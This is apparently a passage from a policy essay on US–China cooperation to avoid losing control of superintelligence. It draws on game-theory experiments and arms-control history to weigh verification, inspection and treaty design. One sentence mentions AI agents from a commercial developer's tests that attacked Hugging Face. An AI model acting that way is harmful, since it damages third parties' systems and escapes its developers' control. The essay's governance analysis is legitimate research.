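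A lead improves safety more when the laggard also agrees to slow down. In the example above, the front-runner's pause cut the risk of catastrophe from 15% to 6%, and all of the remaining risk came from the laggard. The front-runner's promise to pause would be easy to believe because, with C at 2, it would pause anyway, but the laggard would do better by breaking its promise. To make the laggard's promise believable, the front-runner would have to share enough of the prize, or the laggard would have to become more afraid of losing control.

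## Why might states that share this interest still fail to cooperate?

In 2009 governments agreed to keep global warming below 2°C, which they considered the limit of safety, and then pledged emission cuts that were too small to meet that goal. They knew they shared an interest in avoiding a catastrophe. Governments that fear losing control of AI could fail in the same way, even if each would rather hold back together than race.

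### Nobody knows where the danger begins

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) trace the failure of climate negotiations to uncertainty about where the dangerous threshold lies. They tested this explanation in a game with 400 students in groups of ten, without telling them it was about climate. Each student could buy up to 20 chips, ten at €0.10 each and ten at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips in total, each member lost €15. Students announced non-binding pledges before buying.

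Eight of the ten groups that knew both the threshold and the size of the loss reached the threshold. All ten groups that knew the threshold, but only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, also reached it. Cooperation collapsed when the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips. Groups in that condition pledged about 158 chips on average but bought only 77, and even the group that contributed the most had a 93% chance of disaster.

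Cooperation collapses because an uncertain threshold makes one more chip worth less to its buyer. If the threshold is 150 and the other nine players have bought 135 chips, the tenth can buy the last 15 for €6 and avoid losing €15. But if the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, one more chip lowers the chance of disaster by at most one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer. With the €0.05 payment, the buyer gets back at most €0.20 for a chip that may cost €1. The group as a whole gets back up to €2, so all the players would be better off if they all bought more, but a player who buys a €1 chip alone loses money.

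AI developers face a similar choice whenever they consider building a more capable system. Suppose each further step in capability is worth 1 to the state that takes it, and each of two states would lose 60 if either lost control of its AI. If both know that the danger begins at the fiftieth step, neither has a reason to take that step. If the danger is equally likely to begin at any of the next 100 steps, the first step carries a 1% risk, which is an expected loss of 0.6 for each state. The state that takes the step still has an expected net gain of 0.4, although the two states together have an expected net loss of 0.2.

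How narrow does the uncertainty have to be? Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, derived a dividing line. Players can sustain full cooperation if

R ≤ X / (c − b)

where R is the width of the range in which the threshold may lie, X is each player's loss in a disaster, c is the cost of an expensive chip and b is what the buyer gets back from it. In their game the line falls at 15 / 0.95, or about 15.8 chips. They compared five ranges, all centred on 150, with ten groups of ten for each.

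| Threshold | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | None | 55% |
| 135–165 | None | 46% |
| 100–200 | None | 18% |

These students chose only once, whereas governments can watch each other and adjust. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, gave groups of six people ten rounds in which to contribute money. When the groups knew that the threshold was $120, 90% of them reached it. When it could be anywhere from $0 to $240, only 30% contributed that much. When a surprise warning halfway through narrowed the range to between $108 and $132, 70% contributed at least $120, though with ten groups in each condition the difference from 30% could be due to chance. After a vaguer warning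 of $84 to $156, only 40% did. Even after the precise warning, only 20% of groups paid the $132 needed to be certain of reaching the threshold.

States that know where the danger threshold lies may still fail to cooperate if staying below it requires a large sacrifice. In Hurlstone, White and Newell's *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, 750 people played a game in groups of five. Every group met a known contribution target that required half of its money. When the known target required three quarters, only 64% of groups met it, and when the target was also uncertain, 28% did. Giving up superintelligence would presumably feel more like meeting the higher target.

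For AI, the threshold is the level of capability at which people could no longer regain control. Experts don't agree on whether one exists, let alone on where it lies to within 10%. Taken literally, the experiments suggest that fear alone won't restrain two great powers. But the experiments used larger groups and much smaller stakes, and both differences affect how well the results apply to this case.

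Small groups are more likely to succeed. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020), Wang, Jusup and colleagues gave Chinese students a known target and let them exchange simple answers about their mood and expectations. More than 90% of groups of three succeeded, compared with 60% of groups of seven and about 20% of groups of eleven. None of these experiments used groups of two, but Barrett and Dannenberg's formula suggests that two players could tolerate more uncertainty. If each player's expected share stays at 15 chips, two players face an expected threshold of 30. A range of 15 chips, just inside the dividing line, would then extend 25% either side of the expected threshold, compared with 5% for ten players. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* makes the related point that large emitters such as China and the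 United States can decide through their own cuts whether the world crosses a threshold.

Larger potential losses also help. If each player stood to lose €150 instead of €15, the dividing line would move to about 158 chips, and even the widest range in the table would fall within it. A government that expected to lose everything could therefore have reason to hold back despite great uncertainty. It would still need to trust its rival, because doing nothing remains a stable outcome in this game however large the loss.

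Cooperating on AI is harder than cooperating in the game in one respect. There, every chip a player contributes reduces the danger, so a player who gives more can make up for one who gives less. But a state that holds back from building superintelligence does nothing to stop a rival from building it alone.

The best remedy is probably for governments to set a legal limit well below the range where the danger might begin. They can know exactly where that limit is even if they never know where the danger begins. But a state that slightly exceeds the limit will usually suffer no disaster, so the treaty has to supply the penalty. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest restricting trade with countries that stay out, or adopting technical standards that become more valuable to each country as others adopt them.

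### One government says 20%, the other 1%

Suppose two equally capable governments both consider catastrophe nine times as bad as a safe victory is good, and defeat as bad as victory is good. The worried government thinks that whoever builds superintelligence has a 20% chance of losing control of it. The confident government puts the chance at 1%. If they both build, each expects to win half the time. With a safe victory worth 1, their own estimates give these payoffs:

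| Outcome for the government | Worried (20%) | Confident (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| It builds alone | −1.00 | 0.90 |
| Both build | −1.80 | −0.09 |
| It holds back alone | −2.60 | −1.08 |

The confident government is in a prisoner's dilemma, so it builds no matter what its rival does. The worried government is in a stag hunt and would hold back if it could trust its rival to do the same. But it can work out that its rival will build, so it builds too and expects to lose 1.80.

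The confident government still slightly prefers mutual restraint to a mutual race, so it might sign a treaty and then break it by building alone. A penalty of more than 0.90 for doing so would deter it. The worried government could also pay it to hold back. A payment of 0.95 would leave the confident government better off than building alone, and would leave the worried one at −0.95 instead of −1.80.

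But that payment is worth almost as much as winning the race, so a government that expected to be paid for doubting the danger would have a reason to exaggerate its doubts. A government that was falling behind would have a reason to exaggerate the danger to get its rival to stop. Each can therefore dismiss the other's stated estimate of the danger as a bargaining position, even when it is sincere.

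Evidence could bring estimates of AI risk closer together, but argument alone may not. In the spring of 2023, 22 forecasters and AI specialists spent eight weeks debating the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The median estimate fell from 25% to 20% among the worried half and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptical half. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main reason they still disagreed.

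The two governments don't have to agree on the exact risk. In the example, each needs only to put it above 10%. A serious incident in the confident government's own laboratories might do more than any foreign expert could to raise its estimate above that level.

Beliefs about risk also matter less if cooperation is nearly as valuable as victory. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) assumes a 10% chance of catastrophe without coordination, and that winning is worth at most 1.5 times as much as cooperating. It finds that a state would need odds of about 3 to 1 on winning before it made sense to defect. If defeat and catastrophe are both worth 0, the required chance of winning is 1 / (0.9 × 1.5), or about 74%. Lowering the risk of catastrophe to 1% reduces that only to 67%. But if winning is worth three times as much as cooperating, defecting makes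 sense at the 10% risk once the chance of winning is above 37%. How much a state prefers winning to cooperating may therefore matter more than how dangerous it thinks AI is.

### Who gains more, and who keeps the bargain later

The political scientist Joseph Grieco argued in 1988 that states turn down agreements that would benefit them if they expect a rival to benefit more, because the rival may later use the difference against them. He wrote a state's satisfaction with a deal as

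U = V − k(W − V)

where V is its own gain, W is its partner's gain and k is how much it minds a gap. If a deal is worth 3 to one state and 5 to its rival, the first state gets 1 when k is 1 and −1 when k is 2. In the second case it refuses, even though it would gain 3.

Disputes like this could easily arise over AI. The United States has about five times as much AI computing power as China, so an equal cap on both would remove most of that advantage. A freeze at current levels would preserve the advantage, and China could object that the treaty made it permanently second. Since AI capabilities are hard to measure, both governments might sincerely believe that the same agreement favoured the other.

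*Against racing to AGI* (Dung, 2025) points out that an agreement that stops a rival also keeps it from gaining a decisive advantage, which is the main benefit that advocates of racing promise. So the more a government fears being dominated by a rival's AI, the more it should value a reliable halt. But a halt won't satisfy a government that wants to dominate others, because it also takes away that government's own chance to do so.

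A halt also has to remain reliable after the balance of power changes. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon showed how an expected shift in power can cause a war even when both sides know all the facts. Suppose states A and B divide something worth 1 a year for ten years. If they fight, the winner takes all of it, and each side loses the equivalent of 0.1 a year to the war. This year they are evenly matched, so B can expect 0.4 a year from fighting, or 4 in total. From next year A would win 90% of the time, so it could expect 0.8 a year from fighting and would accept no less, leaving B with at most 0.2 a year. Even if A gave B everything this year, B would get at most 2.8 in total, so B does better by fighting now.

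Even if A gives B everything this year, B can expect only 0.2 in each of the next nine years, for a total of 2.8 from peace. B therefore attacks now. A would gladly promise an even split for all ten years, which would give B 5, but B knows that A will do better by breaking that promise once A is stronger.

Nuclear weapons make such an attack much less likely between the United States and China, but the same problem weakens any promise about what happens after one of them has superintelligence. The leading state can offer to share the benefits if the other slows down, but once it has superintelligence, the other may have no way to enforce that offer. A promise to hand over benefits in instalments, while both sides can still retaliate, is more believable. A halt is more believable still because it is meant to prevent the shift in power, though both sides will worry about what happens when it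 ends.

Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI itself might help countries make binding commitments. That could help keep the peace once AGI exists, but it would come too late to help governments decide whether to build it.

Fearon himself doubts that the shift would be so large. In Perry World House's collection, he argues that AGI would not give any state a reliable way to destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons or to block every missile fired in retaliation. Nobody could test such a plan under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, disconnect its systems from networks or find other ways to deliver a weapon. So the loser of an AI race could still deter an invasion. Karl Mueller replies in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe about a technology, so even a mistaken fear of a disarming strike could be dangerous.

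Governments can act directly to reduce the fear of coming second in the AI race. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. Although the strategy is not meant to win the race or slow it, it could make restraint easier, because a government that expects to survive coming second needs less trust in its rivals before it holds back.

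Expecting to deal with each other for a long time can also make it harder for states to reach an agreement, as Fearon argued in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998). The threat of retaliation does more to discourage cheating, but the terms of a lasting agreement are also worth more, so each side has more reason to hold out for better ones. Washington and Beijing could both want a thirty-year moratorium and spend five years arguing about where to set the limit, while their companies continued the work it would restrict. A short, renewable agreement would give them less to argue about, but each side would wonder what the other was preparing to do when it expired.

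### Inspection that gives away too much

An inspector who sees enough to confirm that a state is complying may also see enough to help a rival attack it. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this trade-off is the main obstacle to arms control. An agreement can work only if inspections catch cheating without revealing so much that they endanger the inspected state. If cheating is easy to hide, this may be impossible, and states that would both prefer to arm less will arm anyway.

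They find the problem in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among other cases. United Nations inspectors needed wide access to be sure that Iraq had given up its banned weapons. American intelligence used the inspections to spy on the Iraqi leadership, and in December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed the country. Even a government that was hiding no banned weapons would have had reason to keep such inspectors away from its leaders and their guards.

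AI may worsen the trade-off between transparency and security. Inspectors can't carry off the missiles they count, but an AI model is a set of files, so an inspector with full access could copy the system the treaty was meant to restrain. Even a summary of how a developer trained its model might save a rival months of work.

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing for Perry World House, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Military and civilian AI often work in the same way and run on the same equipment, so inspectors checking one would have to examine the other, and would see commercial as well as military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies, which would make military systems recognisable through watermarks, distinct hardware or special safety protocols.

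A label that reliably separated military models from civilian ones could make an agreement on military AI possible, but it would do much less to prevent loss of control. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from a commercial developer's tests, so the label would not have identified them as dangerous.

The more promising reply is to inspect chips and electricity use, which a state could allow without handing over its models. Large training runs need a great deal of both, so these checks might catch cheating without revealing enough to threaten the state's security. This works only as long as dangerous development needs equipment that is hard to hide.

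### The least careful developer decides

A treaty between two governments has to restrain everyone who could build a dangerous system. Rendall and colleagues describe the "unilateralist's curse", in which several developers each judge whether a step is safe and the least cautious one determines the outcome. This can happen even if none of them is reckless. If each has an independent 5% chance of mistaking a dangerous system for a safe one, the chance that at least one does is about 10% with two developers and 40% with ten.

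Superintelligence will probably also become cheaper to build. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually let people develop it on widely available hardware. If algorithmic progress halved the computing power required every year, a system that needed 100,000 chips today would need about 100 in ten years. Theft and open release could spread capable models faster, and developers can't recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it.

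The objection that a treaty between Washington and Beijing would only let someone else reach AGI first seems weak for the next few years. The two countries have about 90% of the world's AI computing power, and any newcomer would need chips from a handful of suppliers. They could also agree more easily to stop newcomers than to restrain themselves. Fearon thinks the greatest danger from AGI is that it could put weapons of mass destruction within reach of small groups, which neither government wants.

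The objection is much stronger over decades. A ban on large training runs would not stop researchers from finding better algorithms, and each improvement would make it possible for more people to build the forbidden system. A treaty might therefore provide time to learn how to control superintelligence, or to build defences against it, but it could not postpone the problem forever.

### People who gain from a race

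In the late 1950s, American politicians, journalists and Air Force officers warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviets had only a handful of intercontinental missiles and that the United States was far ahead. Many of those who warned of the gap believed in it, but the warnings also brought the Air Force money and gave politicians an issue to campaign on.

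A company can use a similar alarm about AI to argue that regulation would help China, an official can use it to ask for a larger budget, and a commentator can use it to attract a larger audience. The harm from an unnecessary race is spread across everyone, so few people have as strong a reason to argue against it. In August 2026, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". He may well be right that such measures would benefit the country, but they would also benefit Meta.

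Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, goes further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026). Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying that the story that China is racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", though he allows that some of them believe it. Rendall and colleagues largely agree, and say that, at least in public, China does not obviously talk or behave as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first.

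There is real evidence of Chinese ambition in AI. In 2017 the government set a goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. DeepSeek is one of the country's leading developers, and its founder has said the company aims to build AGI. Alibaba has announced a plan for superintelligence. An American official who read only these statements could reasonably conclude that a race was under way.

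But they don't show that China plans to dominate the world through superintelligence, which Ó hÉigeartaigh denies. A government can want to lead in AI, as it might in electric cars, without having that aim. Chinese policy has heavily emphasized spreading AI through factories, hospitals and public services. Chinese companies have also released many of their best models for anyone to download, which is hard to reconcile with seeking a monopoly. In 2024, by contrast, a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

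The evidence of Chinese restraint is also inconclusive. China has far fewer advanced chips than the United States, so its government might be holding back only because it can't yet compete, and it could hide a secret programme. Public evidence shows that Chinese companies are pursuing AGI and that their government wants to lead in AI, but it doesn't prove that the state is racing to build superintelligence. American policy should allow for that possibility without treating it as a fact, because if the United States races in the mistaken belief that China already is, China could start racing in response.

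Better intelligence ended the missile gap as a political issue, but the United States still built a very large missile force. Correcting mistaken beliefs about China might likewise leave AI companies' incentives unchanged. A treaty could change some of those incentives. Vaynman and Volpe think companies would accept common standards if governments paid more for compliant systems, helped cover the cost of compliance and kept non-compliant firms out of valuable markets. Companies that profited from restraint would have a reason to lobby for it.

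### Which obstacles could governments remove?

Better treaty design could help most with the problems of inspection and the number of developers. Making inspections that reveal fewer secrets is partly an engineering problem, and the two leading states can already restrain most others. Both remedies work only while dangerous AI requires scarce equipment, so governments have limited time to use them.

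Different beliefs about the risk come next because better information could remove this obstacle most directly. The information would have to be striking, since two months of discussion did little to change the forecasters' views. Uncertainty about where the danger begins is harder to resolve, because a warning precise enough to help may arrive only when the danger is very close. Penalties for crossing an agreed line are more promising for this problem than further research, although research could still help governments decide where to draw the line.

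The fear that a rival will gain more from an agreement, or break it once stronger, is even harder to overcome. Fair terms, commitments carried out in stages and stronger defences can reassure a government that wants to be safe, but not one that wants supremacy. In Roussel and colleagues' terms, diplomacy can help states in the Trust world but not those in the Preemption world.

Domestic politics is probably the hardest obstacle to remove, because the people who gain from a race also help decide whether the government looks for a way out of it. The obstacle would remain until the race began to harm them or they lost influence over the decision. A treaty could help bring about either change, but the government would first have to negotiate it over their objections.

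## What do earlier agreements between rivals show?

Thomas Greminger, who heads the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), thinks fear could lead the United States and China to cooperate. In GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026), he points out that states with very different world views have cooperated on the ozone layer and nuclear proliferation. He writes that a "shared perception of threat may be sufficient" to get rivals to negotiate.

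The United States and the Soviet Union began talks on controlling atomic weapons in 1946, less than a year after the first atomic bombs were dropped, but reached no agreement. Some later talks between rivals succeeded, and fear alone doesn't explain which ones.

### Atomic energy, 1946

After Hiroshima, many Americans expected the next major war to wipe out cities and kill millions. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, endorsed a plan by a group of consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company. The plan was radical, as Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) describe in *International Control of Powerful Technology*. A United Nations body would own the world's uranium mines and every plant that could help make a bomb. The planners doubted that inspectors could catch a government cheating in its own plants, so they proposed barring governments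 from having dangerous plants. The new body would spread its facilities among countries, so that no state would be far behind if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs in stages.

Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the United Nations that June, made it tougher. Acheson's committee had left out enforcement to avoid suggesting that it mistrusted the Soviet Union, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. Baruch insisted on "immediate and certain" punishment that no member of the Security Council could veto. He also wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet uranium. The United States could then have withdrawn with the results, having given up almost nothing. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, complained that the Soviets held only two cards, their research and their uranium, and that Washington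 was asking to see both before deciding whether to keep playing.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order, in which states would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, then work out how to check compliance. At the time, only the United States had any. At the end of December, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and their abstentions in practice ended it. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

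Zaidi and Dafoe think any one of several problems would have made the plan fail. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have revealed targets to American bombers. Any order for the plan's stages favoured one side. The two governments were also already quarrelling over Europe and Iran.

The leaders may not have shared the public's fear. Stalin does not appear to have feared the bomb or an arms race, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up building his own bomb. Many American officials weren't worried about an arms race either, because they thought the Soviet Union lacked the uranium and the industry to compete. So 1946 is weaker evidence against Greminger than it first seems. It shows that fear among the public and scientists was not enough to produce an agreement, but we can learn little from it about what two frightened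 governments would have done. It is also a single case, and historians know much less about the Soviet side of it.

### A ban without inspectors

The same rivals later tried to ban biological weapons, which can also harm the country that uses them. Britain proposed a worldwide ban in July 1969, and President Nixon ended the American offensive programme that November. According to *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, he was under pressure at the time over the use of tear gas and defoliants in Vietnam.

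The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in April 1972 and in force since March 1975, forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The British draft of the treaty prohibited research and provided for on-site verification, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions, according to Leitenberg (2014) in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

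At the end of 1971, while this text was being drafted, the Soviet leadership approved a large expansion of its own programme. The programme grew to between 40 and 50 facilities, some of them under a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Its reserve factories could have started making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. In October 1989 the director of one of its main institutes defected to Britain and described what he knew. American and British leaders and officials then pressed the Soviet government as many as 15 times to close the programme. Mikhail Gorbachev, who knew about it, denied that it existed. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992, but talks on opening Russia's military laboratories collapsed four years later.

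The documents that might explain why Moscow broke the Biological Weapons Convention are still secret. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, points to the threats the government thought it faced and the way it chose weapons. He also blames ambitious biologists, who had fallen behind the West and used the promise of weapons to get money for genetic engineering. Leitenberg interviewed former officials and concluded that false reports of a hidden American programme, which American agencies had fed to the Soviets, made no difference. If he is right, better reassurance from Washington would not have kept Moscow from breaking the convention.

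Accidents did not stop the Soviet biological weapons programme. In 1937 a Soviet researcher who had unknowingly caught plague in the laboratory travelled to Moscow, where he infected two other people, and all three died. The government moved the institute to an island and carried on. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the authorities blamed bad meat. Officials may have concluded that they could tolerate the danger, because they contained it both times. This is discouraging for people who hope that an AI accident will frighten governments into restraint.

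Diplomats later drafted a protocol that would have added verification. The United States withdrew its support in 2001, partly because it thought the protocol would falsely suggest that inspectors could verify the ban, as *The bioscience revolution & the biological weapons threat* explains.

### A hotline and rules for warships

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials took almost twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Both governments saw that such delays could lead to nuclear war by accident. In June 1963 they agreed to set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow. The line carried text because a hurried interpreter might mistranslate speech. Each side supplied the code tapes for its own messages, so neither had to reveal its better ciphers to the other.

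The hotline proved useful in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, and the United States sent aircraft towards it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow why. An agreement to keep a hotline doesn't need verification, because a government that stays silent mostly hurts itself.

American and Soviet crews often harassed each other at sea, and in May 1967 an American destroyer collided with two Soviet warships on consecutive days. A collision could have started a battle that neither government wanted. In the Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972, the two navies promised to keep clear of each other's formations, to stop simulating attacks by aiming weapons at passing ships, and to give warning of dangerous exercises. Crews could see for themselves when the other side broke these rules, and officers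 from both navies met every year to review complaints. Dangerous encounters became less common, although Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American ships in the Black Sea in 1988. The agreement stayed in force after the Soviet Union collapsed.

Neither arrangement required anyone to give up a ship or a missile, which is probably the main reason they lasted. They did nothing to slow the arms race. An AI incident channel would let one government warn another of a serious AI incident. Like the hotline, it would not require either side to give up any AI systems, and it would not slow the race to build them.

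### Limits that both sides could check

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union also limited their defences against missiles. Each feared that a rival with good defences might strike first, and each expected to build more missiles if the other built defences. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each side two defended sites with up to 100 interceptors each, and a 1974 amendment cut this to one site. The parties monitored each other by satellite and promised not to interfere with that monitoring. American analysts spotted a forbidden radar near Krasnoyarsk in 1983. The Soviet government denied for six years that the radar broke the treaty, then admitted it and tore the radar down. The treaty ended on 13 June 2002, when the United States withdrew. President George W. Bush wanted defences against small attacks by hostile states or terrorists, and no longer thought the treaty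 worth keeping for the sake of relations with Russia.

By the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union had missiles in Europe that could hit their targets within about ten minutes, which left leaders almost no time to think. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two sides destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991 and let each other's inspectors confirm it. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. The United States left the treaty on 2 August 2019, blaming the Russian missile. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined, could build such missiles without limit.

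New START, which took effect in February 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. Each country could carry out up to 18 on-site inspections a year, and they exchanged data on their forces. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation, citing Western support for Ukraine, but said it would respect the limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Its text allowed only one extension, which the parties had used in 2021, and they had not negotiated a successor.

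Verification worked in these cases. Satellites detected the radar, American intelligence detected the cruise missile, and inspectors counted warheads for nine years. The treaties ended because at least one government no longer wanted what they provided, or no longer wanted it enough to tolerate the other side's behaviour. The arms control scholar Allan Krass, quoted by Katzke and Futerman, called verification at most "a tool" for governments that already recognise the danger of an arms race and have the will to act.

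### Why the ozone layer was easier to save

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers once put in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone layer that shields people from ultraviolet light. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, industrialised countries agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. They later agreed to stop almost entirely by 1996. Poorer countries got ten extra years, and from 1990 a fund helped them with the cost. Every country has now joined, and they have eliminated about 99% of the substances the protocol controls.

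Leaders recognised a real danger, but avoiding it also cost little. Chemical companies could develop and sell substitutes. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that halving CFC use would cost the country about $21 billion over the long run and bring benefits worth about $1.4 trillion, including avoided skin cancers, even if no other country followed. The United States therefore gained from restraint whatever other countries did, so it faced neither a prisoner's dilemma nor a stag hunt.

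The protocol penalized staying out, which gave countries with less to gain a reason to join. Members could not trade CFCs with non-members or import refrigerators and other goods containing CFCs from them. A country that stayed out therefore lost customers, and lost more each time another country joined.

Cheating has also been hard to hide, because CFCs end up in air that anyone can sample. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one CFC were rising, although production should have stopped years earlier. Researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after Chinese authorities acted.

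### Telling a weapon from an ordinary machine

Missiles were much easier to inspect than biological weapons would have been. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) tries to explain such differences with two properties of a technology.

*Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how people develop it, where they deploy it, and how fast they could convert it from one use to the other. A battleship has armour and heavy guns that no merchant ship needs, but a laboratory studying a microbe to make a vaccine may look just like one studying it to make a weapon.

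*Integration* is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Nuclear technology is important but confined to a few isolated sites, so an inspector at a reactor learns little about a country's tanks or car industry. But an inspector at a drone factory may learn a lot about other military and commercial products.

Inspectors have to look closely at a technology whose military and civilian uses look alike, but a close look reveals too much if the technology is everywhere. Governments can often manage one of these problems, for example by accepting intrusive inspections of something isolated or by watching something visible from a distance. Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone, the category for technologies with both problems.

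| Agreement or proposal | Is military use easy to tell apart? | How widely is the technology used? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan (nuclear technology) | No | Little | No agreement |
| Biological Weapons Convention | No | Little by armed forces, widely by civilians | Ban without verification, secretly broken |
| Incidents at Sea (warships) | Yes | Widely by both | Rules of conduct that lasted |
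| ABM Treaty (missile defence) | Yes | Widely by both | Limits checked by satellite for 30 years |
| INF Treaty (shorter-range missiles) | Yes | Widely by armed forces, little by civilians | Ban with 13 years of inspections |
| New START (long-range missiles) | Yes, since about 1970 | Little | Limits with inspections for nine years |

Two of these placements are approximate. The closest category to missile defence that Vaynman and Volpe rate is air defence in general. Their rating for ships concerns limits on navies, which the Incidents at Sea Agreement did not impose. The hotline has no row because it restricted no technology.

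The Baruch Plan shows that the two properties leave out whether a state wants the weapon. Inspections of nuclear plants would have been possible in 1946, though intrusive, but Stalin wanted a bomb. The technology had much the same character when many states accepted inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. West German officials worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they also saw an advantage in proving to Moscow that they had no bomb. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge this kind of limit. Their argument is about the obstacles that a technology creates when other things are equal.

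Their best evidence comes from cases in which the technology changed. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles. The Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its missiles and its space programme, so the Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets still stood on open launch pads. American analysts could now tell them apart from above, so the United States dropped its demand for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

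The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban nuclear weapons in space in 1967, but three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989, even as the two governments reached agreements about missiles. In the 1960s American intelligence was confident that it could recognise a bomb in orbit, and the 1967 treaty needed no inspectors. A decade later, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and Soviet negotiators kept asking to put the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons.

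This is good evidence, but other things changed too. Between 1964 and 1972 the Soviet Union caught up with the United States in long-range missiles, and a government that has caught up may be more willing to accept a cap. Zaidi and Dafoe also suspect that equal strength would have made a deal easier in 1946. Vaynman and Volpe themselves judged that 23 of their 29 historical episodes strongly support their theory, and a sceptic might have judged some of them differently.

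### The agreements we never hear about

Histories of arms control mostly cover treaties that governments signed, and governments tend to sign treaties whose terms they expect to be able to accept over time. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states often comply with treaties because the treaties require little more than the states would have done anyway. The hotline's long life is therefore very weak evidence that a demanding treaty on superintelligence would last.

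Undiscovered cheating adds to the bias. If no one had defected from the Soviet biological weapons programme, the convention might still count as a success. And where rivals never thought an agreement worth proposing, there are no failed talks to study.

Vaynman and Volpe did better than most by including technologies on which talks failed or never began. But they left out technologies that support weapons without being weapons, such as electricity and microprocessors. Most of these would have fallen in the dead zone, and no international agreement has limited any of them for the sake of arms control. The omission matters because they describe AI as more like electricity than like a missile. However, states had little to gain from restraint in those cases, as they point out, and nobody thought that electric motors might escape human control.

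### Which lessons carry over to AI?

Writing for Perry World House, Vaynman and Volpe reject the popular idea of copying, for AI, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants. Countries tolerate nuclear inspectors because the inspectors see little besides the plants, and AI inspectors would see much more.

Katzke and Futerman agree that AI in general is in the dead zone, but they think superintelligence is not. They expect a superintelligence project to need an enormous and conspicuous data centre, and they point out that a technology nobody has built yet can't be part of the economy. A government could keep that data centre separate from the computers that run its military AI, so inspectors would learn little about its armed forces.

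They are right that a narrower target is easier to control. But they assume that a superintelligence project would look different from a commercial one, and the companies most likely to build superintelligence already train their commercial models in some of the world's largest data centres. A treaty could avoid this problem by limiting all training above a certain size, whatever its purpose. Inspectors would then need to check only the size of a training run, assuming they could measure it. Such a treaty would threaten secrets less, but it would be a greater threat to profits because the limit would apply to products that companies want to sell.

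Governments can also make a technology easier to control. They moved missiles into silos to protect them from attack, which happened to make the missiles recognisable. With AI, they could do something similar deliberately by requiring companies to carry out their most dangerous work in a few separate buildings.

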